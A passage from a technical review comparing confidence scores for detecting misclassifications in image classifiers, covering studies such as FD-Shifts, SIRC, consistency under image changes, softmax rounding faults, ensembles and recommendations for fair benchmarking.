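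The way the regression combined the signals probably explains the loss. Adding the distance did not make a loss inevitable, because the regression could have given it a weight of zero and kept the ranking from MSP and entropy. But logistic regression fits the probability of an error, while CANARY chooses its weight to maximise failure AUROC. The two methods also scale their inputs differently. On the images used for fitting, the MSP had a mean of 0.981 and a standard deviation of 0.074, so even an MSP of 1 is only 0.26 standard deviations above the mean. Confident predictions are therefore crowded into a narrow band, where a modest distance term can reorder many of them. CANARY's percentiles spread these predictions out evenly. *ShiftGuard* suggests the crowding as an explanation but does not test it, though the extra errors among the most trusted predictions are consistent with it.

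*ShiftGuard* and CANARY also compute their distances differently. *ShiftGuard* calculated its class averages from 931 correctly classified images and used every feature direction, including those that Shin and Kim found largely redundant with the MSP. CANARY used the full training set and only the leftover directions.

The tests also leave different amounts of room for improvement. *ShiftGuard* used clean images and a network with a failure AUROC of 92.3%, while CANARY's ImageNet networks had 84.8% to 88.4% on clean images and were tested on altered ones. If the trend that Shin and Kim report extends that far, CANARY would gain almost nothing on *ShiftGuard*'s network, so the two results are compatible. Using CANARY's percentile method to combine *ShiftGuard*'s distance with the MSP on the same network would show how much of the loss came from the regression.

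Both papers are preprints. *ShiftGuard* has a single author and uses one training run, and the data used to fit its regression included only 76 errors. It is good evidence that a careless combination can do harm, but weak evidence against feature distances in general. CANARY tests many more networks, but its average gains on the three networks in the table are all below one point of failure AUROC.

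### Consistency under small changes to the image

A prediction that changes when the image is rotated by two degrees seems unreliable. In a third preprint, Kalita and Singh tested whether such instability reveals errors that the MSP misses. They applied six mild changes to each image: a slight rotation, higher brightness, higher contrast, faint noise, light blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers, the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same and 1 minus the average change in the MSP. If the predicted class stays the same for five of the six versions and the MSP changes by 0.06 on average, the score is 0.89.

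On clean images, consistency was worse than the MSP in every group of networks. These are three of the groups:

| Networks | Runs | Failure AUROC, MSP (%) | Failure AUROC, consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained convolutional networks with a new last layer | 48 | 87.6 | 81.9 |
| Pretrained vision transformers with a new last layer | 36 | 89.1 | 85.5 |
| Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 92.0 | 90.4 |

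For the first group, the 95% interval for the deficit was 4.3 to 7.3 points, and the score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Each run used only 1,000 test images, so the most accurate networks made about 20 errors. For the CIFAR-10 networks, repeated runs changed the test images and the noise but not the training. The direction of the result is still clear, because consistency beat the MSP in only 3 of those 42 runs.

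Kalita and Singh explain the deficit with a simple inequality. If $\Delta$ is the change in the logits, it can overturn a prediction only if

$$\text{margin} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2.$$

For the child in the suit, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the margin is 2, so the logits must move by at least 1.41 to overturn the prediction, for example if the adult logit falls by 1 and the child logit rises by 1. For the adult in the swimming costume, the margin is 0.5, and a movement of 0.35 can be enough. An overturned prediction therefore mainly indicates a small margin, which can already be calculated from the original logits.

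Consistency can add information only if, among predictions with similar original logits, the changes move the logits of wrong predictions differently from those of correct ones. Kalita and Singh tested this by grouping images with similar margins. Within the groups, the size of the movement separated wrong predictions from correct ones with an AUROC of 51.5%, barely above chance.

Kalita and Singh found an exception for images on which the MSP is badly misleading. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, consistency had a failure AUROC 5 to 11 points higher than the margin. Blur was the most useful change, with 87.8% against 75.3% for the margin, probably because it removes some of the noise and so reverses predictions that the noise caused. However, a user needs labelled examples of similar noise to get this benefit when combining consistency with the MSP. When they fitted the combination on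 other kinds of damage, it gained only 0.2 points on noisy images.

Deliberate attacks, which alter pixels to cause a confident mistake, gave a similar result. On a mixture of clean and weakly attacked images, consistency had a failure AUROC of 87%, compared with 32% for the MSP. An attacker who also optimised for consistency could avoid detection under a somewhat stronger attack, but only 6% of attacks then changed the prediction, down from 98%.

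Averaging the network's confidence over several versions of an image worked better than measuring how much the versions disagree. With mirrored and slightly shifted copies, the averaged confidence reached 93.9% on the networks trained on CIFAR-10, against 92.0% for the MSP. This contradicted Kalita and Singh's earlier prediction that no score of this type would beat the MSP on clean images. In another group of 13 networks, averaging only matched the MSP, at 86.5%. Each extra copy requires another pass through the network, so it is worth checking for a gain on held-out images before using the method.

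## Comparison with softmax under shift and unknown classes

A deployed classifier has to handle blurred pictures, unfamiliar varieties of its known classes and objects from classes it never learned. Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores under all these conditions and found that no specialised score they tested beat softmax-based baselines overall. They did not test OpenMix, CRL or FMFP. They also found a numerical fault that can make softmax scores look much worse than they are.

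### The FD-Shifts study

The benchmark, called FD-Shifts, uses six training datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographed house numbers), iWildCam (wildlife photographs), CAMELYON (tissue slides) and BREEDS (13 broad categories drawn from ImageNet). Jaeger and colleagues tested the classifiers on ordinary test images and, depending on the dataset, under up to three kinds of shift:

- **Corruption.** They damaged the CIFAR images in 15 ways, at five levels of severity.
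- **Sub-class shift.** The class is known but takes an unfamiliar form. For CIFAR-100, they trained on broad classes and left one type of object out of each.
- **New classes.** Some were related to the known ones, such as animals left out of the wildlife training set. Others were very different, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

The scores included the MSP, entropy and the maximum logit, each computed once and also from 50 passes with Monte Carlo dropout. The specialised methods were ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence output. Within each dataset, all scores used the same architecture and training procedure, except where a method required changes. Jaeger and colleagues then repeated part of the comparison with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and added the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's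 features lie from the class averages.

Most results are averages over five training runs. These are some of the AURC values for the convolutional networks, multiplied by 1,000 as elsewhere:

| Test | MSP | MSP with dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers reserve | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 97.5 |
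| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-100, sub-class shift | 230 | 217 | 232 | 376 | 241 |
| iWildCam, ordinary | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
| iWildCam, sub-class shift | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 88.8 | 100 |
| CAMELYON, ordinary | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 |
| CAMELYON, sub-class shift | 143 | 151 | 132 | 218 | 282 |

The specialised methods did well on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset in this field, but much worse on iWildCam. ConfidNet had a slightly lower AURC than the plain MSP on CIFAR-10, but on iWildCam's wildlife photographs its AURC was more than twice that of the MSP. Testing only on CIFAR-10 would not have revealed this difference.

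### How far the verdict goes

No method beat softmax across the whole range of tests, but on the tissue slides ConfidNet halved the AURC of the plain MSP and also did better under shift. Jaeger and colleagues used ten runs on that dataset because its results varied widely, so this advantage may be less certain than it appears from the averages.

Softmax also had two versions in the comparison, and the better one, which averages over dropout, needs 50 passes through the network for each image. Compared with single-pass MSP on ordinary test images, ConfidNet had a lower AURC on three of the six datasets and a higher one on the other three. The difference was negligible on BREEDS and SVHN.

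A user also could not safely choose the dropout version everywhere. With the vision transformer, it raised AURC from 62.5 to 304 on shifted tissue slides and from 9.8 to 18.2 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The verdict is based on whichever softmax version did better on each test, but a user would have to choose one in advance.

Dropout's advantage over ConfidNet came partly from accuracy. On both CIFAR datasets, ConfidNet had the higher failure AUROC, but dropout had the lower AURC because averaging over dropout samples made the classifier more accurate. Jaeger and colleagues count this in dropout's favour because preventing an error is as good as detecting it. The choice of area measure also matters, since Traub and colleagues later showed that AUGRC can rank confidence scores differently from AURC.

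On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the choice of classifier affected AURC far more than the choice of confidence score. Averaging over dropout lowered the convolutional network's AURC from 93.0 to 81.4, while switching to the pretrained transformer with the plain MSP lowered it to 9.8. Most of the transformer's advantage across the benchmark came from its higher accuracy, since its failure AUROC was about the same as that of the convolutional networks.

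Scores designed for OOD detection did best when the new classes were very different from the known ones. They usually lost that advantage when the new classes were related to the known ones, but the Mahalanobis distance still beat the MSP for a transformer trained on some of the SVHN digits and tested on the others, with an AURC of 124 compared with 147. The OOD scores did worse than softmax on corrupted images and unfamiliar sub-classes.

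AURC understates the differences between methods on new classes, because every image from an unknown class counts as an error and raises the lowest possible score. When a CIFAR-10 classifier with 98.8% accuracy receives 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 10,000 from CIFAR-100, even a perfect ordering has an AURC of about 156. The Mahalanobis distance scored 185 and the dropout-averaged MSP 196, a difference of only 6%. But the Mahalanobis distance was about 29 above the minimum and the MSP about 40, so the distance removed about a quarter of the avoidable AURC.

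### When confident predictions round to 1

Computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, and a probability closer to 1 than to that number is stored as exactly 1. This happens to the top softmax probability when its logit exceeds the second-largest by more than about 17 and the other logits are much lower. The threshold is about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic and about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic.

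Suppose two predictions have leads of 18 and 25. The probabilities left for the other classes are about 15 in a billion and 14 in a trillion, so the second prediction is clearly more confident. In 32-bit arithmetic, both have an MSP of exactly 1, so MSP can't rank one above the other.

Jaeger and colleagues discovered the effect when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space. They then found that the usual 32-bit format also caused substantial damage for the vision transformer. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

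| Network | Precision | MSPs rounded to 1 | Failure AUROC (%) | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 16-bit | 41.5% | 91.98 | 8.35 |
| Convolutional | 32-bit | 1.5% | 93.73 | 5.62 |
| Convolutional | 64-bit | 0.0% | 93.73 | 5.62 |
| Vision transformer | 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.30 | 7.61 |
| Vision transformer | 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.85 | 3.48 |
| Vision transformer | 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.90 | 0.95 |

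The predictions are the same at every precision, and the transformer's accuracy stays at 98.76%. But at 32 bits, more than four fifths of its test images share the highest confidence score. On BREEDS, the same problem lowered the transformer's failure AUROC from 94.35% to 88.88%.

A fault in the baseline can make a worse method look like an improvement. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 1.48, which is less than half that of the 32-bit MSP (3.48) but more than 50% worse than that of the 64-bit MSP (0.95). The rounding affects only the baseline because the Mahalanobis distance does not pass through a softmax.

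Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax or dividing them by a temperature first. Converting the finished probabilities is too late, because the order has already gone. Another option avoids both the rounding and the small reordering that a temperature can cause:

$$-\ln\sum_{k\ne\hat{y}} e^{z_k-z_{\hat{y}}}.$$

This score ranks predictions exactly as an unrounded MSP would, because the MSP equals 1/(1 + the sum). For the two predictions with leads of 18 and 25 over a single rival, the scores are 18 and 25, which are easy to distinguish in 32-bit arithmetic.

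An undertrained baseline causes the same kind of inflation. Yan and Weng's rerun suggests that this may have happened with OpenMix on ResNet110.

### Rejecting errors and unknown classes together

FD-Shifts removes errors on known classes from its new-class tests, so those tests measure only how well a score finds unknown classes. A deployed system has to use one threshold to reject both misclassified inputs from known classes and inputs from unknown classes, so Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that a good confidence estimate should detect both.

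In the supplement to the OpenMix paper, Zhu and colleagues report FPR95 on unknown classes for OpenMix and other methods, averaged over six test sets. FPR95 is the share of unknown-class images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images. Energy is a score computed on the ordinary network, and the other rows use differently trained networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | CIFAR-10, WRN | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | CIFAR-100, WRN | CIFAR-100, DenseNet |
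|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.69% | 40.83% | 48.60% | 81.68% | 77.53% | 77.03% |
| CRL | 51.18% | 40.83% | 47.28% | 81.67% | 79.08% | 75.77% |
| FMFP | 39.50% | 26.83% | 35.12% | 80.19% | 70.98% | 72.87% |
| OpenMix | 39.72% | 16.86% | 32.75% | 74.66% | 68.87% | 66.63% |
| Energy | 33.98% | 25.48% | 30.01% | 74.42% | 74.93% | 68.36% |
| LogitNorm | 29.72% | 12.97% | 19.72% | 63.49% | 57.38% | 61.56% |
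| Outlier exposure | 5.28% | 3.49% | 5.25% | 59.85% | 49.02% | 53.03% |

OpenMix improved on the ordinary MSP in all six settings, as it had at detecting errors in the original tests, and in that sense it is a unified method. But it was much worse than outlier exposure at detecting unknown classes, although both trained on the same outliers. FMFP, which needs no outliers, matched OpenMix on ResNet110 with CIFAR-10 and was less effective in the other five settings.

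The choice between OpenMix and outlier exposure depends on how often unknown classes appear. With thresholds that keep 95% of correct predictions, a ResNet110 trained on CIFAR-10 accepts about 199 errors per 10,000 known-class images with OpenMix and 293 with outlier exposure. But it also accepts about 397 of every 1,000 unknown-class images with OpenMix and only 53 with outlier exposure. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, outlier exposure is the better choice when there are more than about 270 unknown-class images for every 10,000 known-class images.

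On CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives about 3,300, because outlier exposure adds many more errors there and detects unknown classes less well. Both figures are rough because the published results for errors and for unknown classes use slightly different thresholds, which differ more on CIFAR-100.

A simple argument explains why a good joint score needs two quantities. If all accepted mistakes cost the same, the system should rank inputs by the probability that the prediction is right, which is

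$$P(\text{known} \mid x)\times P(\hat{y}\text{ is right} \mid x, \text{known}).$$

An image that has an even chance of belonging to a known class, and is 90% likely to be an adult if it does, gets a score of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A typical known-class image that is 70% likely to be an adult gets nearly 0.70 and should rank higher. Outlier exposure produces a similar order, which is correct when half of the inputs like the first image belong to unknown classes but wrong when every input belongs to a known class. Its training fixes the balance between the two factors, but the share of unknown classes in deployment may be quite different.

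### SIRC: a second score for unusual images

In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) keep the trained network and combine two scores. They assign a loss of $\beta$ to an accepted error on a known class and $1-\beta$ to an accepted unknown-class image, then average the loss over accepted inputs. A user can choose $\beta$, but usually knows little about what share of inputs will come from unknown classes.

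A score that detects out-of-distribution images well can do poorly when misclassified images must be rejected too. With a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes and tested on plant photographs from iNaturalist, energy separated unknown classes from all known-class images better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) did. But this was because it gave misclassified images scores closer to those of correct predictions. Energy separated unknown-class images from correct predictions no better than the MSP did, so it was worse for rejecting both misclassified and unknown-class images.

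Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), uses a primary score $S_1$, such as the MSP, and a secondary score $S_2$ that tends to be low for unknown classes. One choice for $S_2$ is the sum of the absolute feature values. The combined score is

$$C = -\left(S_1^{\max}-S_1\right)\left(1+e^{-b(S_2-a)}\right)$$

where $S_1^{\max}$ is 1 for the MSP. Xia and Bouganis set $a$ three standard deviations below the average of $S_2$ on known-class images, and $b$ to 1 divided by the standard deviation. Neither setting requires examples of unknown classes.

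Suppose a photograph of a bicycle gets a high MSP from the classifier for adults, children and dogs, but its secondary score is six standard deviations below average:

| Image | MSP | Secondary score, in standard deviations from the average | Multiplier | SIRC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | 0.95 | 0 | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| Child in a suit | 0.84 | 0 | 1.05 | −0.17 |
| Adult in a swimming costume | 0.51 | 0 | 1.05 | −0.51 |
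| Bicycle | 0.95 | −6 | 21.1 | −1.05 |

The bicycle falls from joint first place to last, while the other three images keep their order. SIRC therefore leaves the mistake on the child uncorrected but creates no new mistakes among typical images. Adding the two scores with a fixed weight would let ordinary variation in $S_2$ reorder the known-class images. Multiplying them would make the ranking sensitive to a constant added to $S_2$.

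In tests with several convolutional networks and a wide range of unknown images, from textures to medical pictures, SIRC consistently matched or beat MSP, while existing OOD scores did not. This supports using a second score as a correction. The tests did not include vision transformers, and the method assumes that $S_2$ carries little information about errors on known classes. Users should check this assumption on held-out images.

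The formula also gives the secondary score too little influence when the MSP is very close to 1. If the bicycle had an MSP of 0.9999, its score would be −0.002, above that of the ordinary adult. If its MSP rounded to exactly 1, the first factor would be zero and the secondary score could not lower its rank. Users of SIRC therefore need to avoid the rounding fault that Jaeger and colleagues found, especially with very confident networks.

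### Evidence from 523 ImageNet classifiers

FD-Shifts compares many scores on a few networks. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) instead applies mainly the MSP to 523 public ImageNet classifiers and finds large differences between networks.

The best vision transformer reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images it was most confident about, and 95% accuracy at 80% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL did not reach either level at any coverage. A smaller transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM, exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%, even though it had lower overall accuracy and a worse AURC than EfficientNet-V2-XL.

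These comparisons test the MSP of networks as downloaded. The weaker networks may still contain information about their errors that the MSP doesn't capture. For example, Cattelan and Silva's logit normalisation greatly improved EfficientNet-V2-XL's ranking without changing its weights.

The transformer architecture alone does not explain the result either, because transformers trained with other recipes had ordinary results. The amount of data does not explain it. Plex L, a transformer pretrained on 4 billion images and designed for good uncertainty estimates, had a failure AUROC of 87.7%, below the 88.5% of the smaller ViT-L/16-384. ViT-B/32-SAM had no pretraining on a larger dataset. Its training with sharpness-aware minimisation fits the evidence for flat-minima methods, although Galil and colleagues did not isolate that effect.

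Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in the training method under test. Of the methods they compared, knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a teacher network, gave the largest improvement. Distillation almost always raised failure AUROC, even when the teacher itself ranked errors poorly.

They do not establish the reason. One possibility is that a teacher model gives a blurred photograph softer probabilities than a sharp one, so its targets, unlike those of label smoothing, reflect how hard each image is to classify.

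Galil and colleagues also found that temperature scaling usually improved failure AUROC, whereas Zhu and colleagues and Kalita and Singh found almost no benefit. Differences between the networks may explain the disagreement. Networks that improved tended to have fitted temperatures below 1, which suggests underconfidence, while those with temperatures above 1 tended to get worse. The overconfident networks common in CIFAR experiments have temperatures above 1. Rounding cannot explain the improvements, because a temperature below 1 enlarges the logits and makes more probabilities round to 1.

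Monte Carlo dropout made error detection worse in Galil and colleagues' study, although it had helped the convolutional networks in FD-Shifts. Galil and colleagues ranked predictions by the entropy of the averaged output and evaluated the ranking partly by failure AUROC. In FD-Shifts, the best dropout score was usually the averaged softmax probability, and dropout's higher accuracy also improved its AURC. Dropout may therefore improve a classifier without improving the ranking of its errors.

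### Medical images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, which included tissue slides, kidney cells, abdominal scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. The test images mostly came from the same source as the training images, though the tissue slides used for testing came from a different clinical centre.

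No score consistently beat the softmax baseline, including ConfidNet, Monte Carlo dropout, DOCTOR and ensembles of three networks. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated most of the comparison with two other architectures and reached the same conclusion. Failure AUROC was above 75% on every dataset, but a threshold that accepted 80% of correct predictions still accepted a large share of the errors on most datasets.

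Bernhardt and colleagues trained all the networks with dropout and switched it on at test time only for the dropout scores. Some earlier studies compared Monte Carlo dropout with a softmax baseline trained without dropout, which is unfair because dropout during training can itself change how well a network ranks its errors.

TrustScore compares an image's distance in feature space to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. It worked well on some datasets but poorly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes overlapped more in that space, so results on one dataset may not carry over to another.

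The evidence is weaker for the breast ultrasound dataset, which has 780 images, about 156 of them for testing. At 74% accuracy, the network makes about 41 errors on the test images. By a standard approximation, a failure AUROC of 80% would then have a standard error of about 4 points, enough to hide a useful improvement. The retinal test set, with 42,670 images, does not have this problem.

### Deep ensembles

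A deep ensemble averages the class probabilities of several separately trained networks. Suppose three networks give "adult" probabilities of 0.84, 0.60 and 0.30 for the child in the suit. The average is 0.58, so the prediction remains wrong but becomes less confident. For an ordinary adult, probabilities of 0.84, 0.90 and 0.86 average 0.87. The ensemble separates the two images because the networks give similar probabilities for the adult but very different ones for the child. Averaging would not help if all three networks had learned to rely on the suit.

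The evidence for ensembles is good but not uniform. *What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared eight training algorithms at ImageNet scale. The two best options for measuring uncertainty about both known and unknown classes were ensembles of ordinary classifiers and MIMO, which trains a single network to make several predictions at once. Kim, Koo and Hwang's benchmarks also favoured ensembles for joint detection.

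In the medical benchmark, ensembles improved classification on every dataset but did not consistently improve the ranking of errors. Their higher accuracy could still reduce harm. On the abdominal scans, the ensemble raised accuracy from 90.2% to 92.1%, which alone would have lowered AUGRC (multiplied by 1,000) from 18.1 to 14.0 if failure AUROC had stayed at 85%.

A full ensemble of five networks needs five times the training and five times the computation per prediction. Versions that need less computation may lose most of the benefit. Kalita and Singh trained five final layers on top of one fixed network and averaged their outputs. Failure AUROC was 85.4%, compared with 85.1% for a single final layer. All five layers used the same image features, so their predictions could differ little. FD-Shifts did not include deep ensembles, so its conclusions do not cover them either.

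### What limits a selective classifier

A classifier can give disappointing results even when its confidence score is good. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a classifier falls short of an ideal system that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If overall accuracy is $a$, the ideal accuracy at coverage $c$ is 1 up to $c=a$ and $a/c$ beyond it. The gap $\Delta(c)$ is this ideal minus the actual accuracy on accepted inputs, and its integral over all coverages is the E-AURC.

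They bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

The first source of error is Bayes noise, the uncertainty that the input cannot resolve. The second is a classifier too limited to find the most probable class. The third is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. The fourth is the noise of a finite test set, which halves when the set is four times as large. The fifth covers imperfect training and changes in the data.

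Suppose a classifier always picks the most probable class, and each prediction has a 90% chance of being right. At 50% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100%, but any score that uses only the image reaches 90% on average. The entire 10-point gap is therefore unavoidable.

Now suppose half of the predictions are certain to be right and each of the others has an 80% chance of being right. Overall accuracy is again 90%, and a random ordering again has a gap of 10 points at 50% coverage, but this time a perfect confidence score would remove the whole gap. Two classifiers with the same accuracy and the same gap can therefore need different remedies.

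The terms can overlap, so their sum can exceed the gap. In the second example, the first and third terms are both 10 points, which makes the bound 20 points for a gap of 10. The printed formula for the second term appears to contain a mistake. In a two-class problem where class 1 has a 40% chance for every input, a classifier that always predicts class 1 has a gap of 60 points at 40% coverage, but the printed terms add up to only 40. The bound holds if the second term instead measures how far the predicted class's probability falls below that of the most probable class.

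With that correction, the analysis still helps in choosing a remedy. Rabanser and Papernot recommend repeated labels for noisy data, a larger network or distillation for limited capacity, and adaptation to the new data for shift. In experiments on artificial data and on image and language tasks, they confirmed that noise and limited capacity can each cause a large gap. They also found that corrections using the network's features improve the ordering more than those that only rescale confidence.

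### Requirements for a fair comparison

These studies suggest several conditions that a new method should meet before a claim to beat softmax is convincing:

1. **Equal training.** The baseline needs the same architecture, data augmentation, dropout and tuning effort as the new method. If the method uses outliers or processes more images per step, one control should receive the same extra computation without the outliers.
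2. **A sound softmax score.** Researchers should compute it in 64-bit arithmetic or with the equivalent logarithmic formula, and report how many predictions tie. If they tune the new score on held-out images, they should also give the baseline a tuned temperature or logit normalisation.
3. **Inexpensive rivals.** Averaging checkpoints costs little. A method that needs several passes or several networks should face a deep ensemble with a similar computing budget.
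4. **Accuracy and ranking.** If training changes the predictions, the paper should report accuracy and AUGRC as well as failure AUROC.
5. **Varied tests with settings fixed in advance.** These should include ordinary errors, corrupted images, unfamiliar sub-classes and unknown classes, on more than one type of dataset. Nobody should choose a score or a parameter after seeing the test results.
6. **A realistic mixture.** A method meant to reject both errors and unknown classes needs a test that contains both, with one threshold. The paper should vary the share of unknown classes and the relative costs, because either can change which method is better.
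7. **Enough errors and repeated training.** A test set of 10,000 images contains only 100 errors if accuracy is 99%. The paper should state the number of errors and the variation between training runs, since resampling the test images for one trained network does not show how much a second run would differ.
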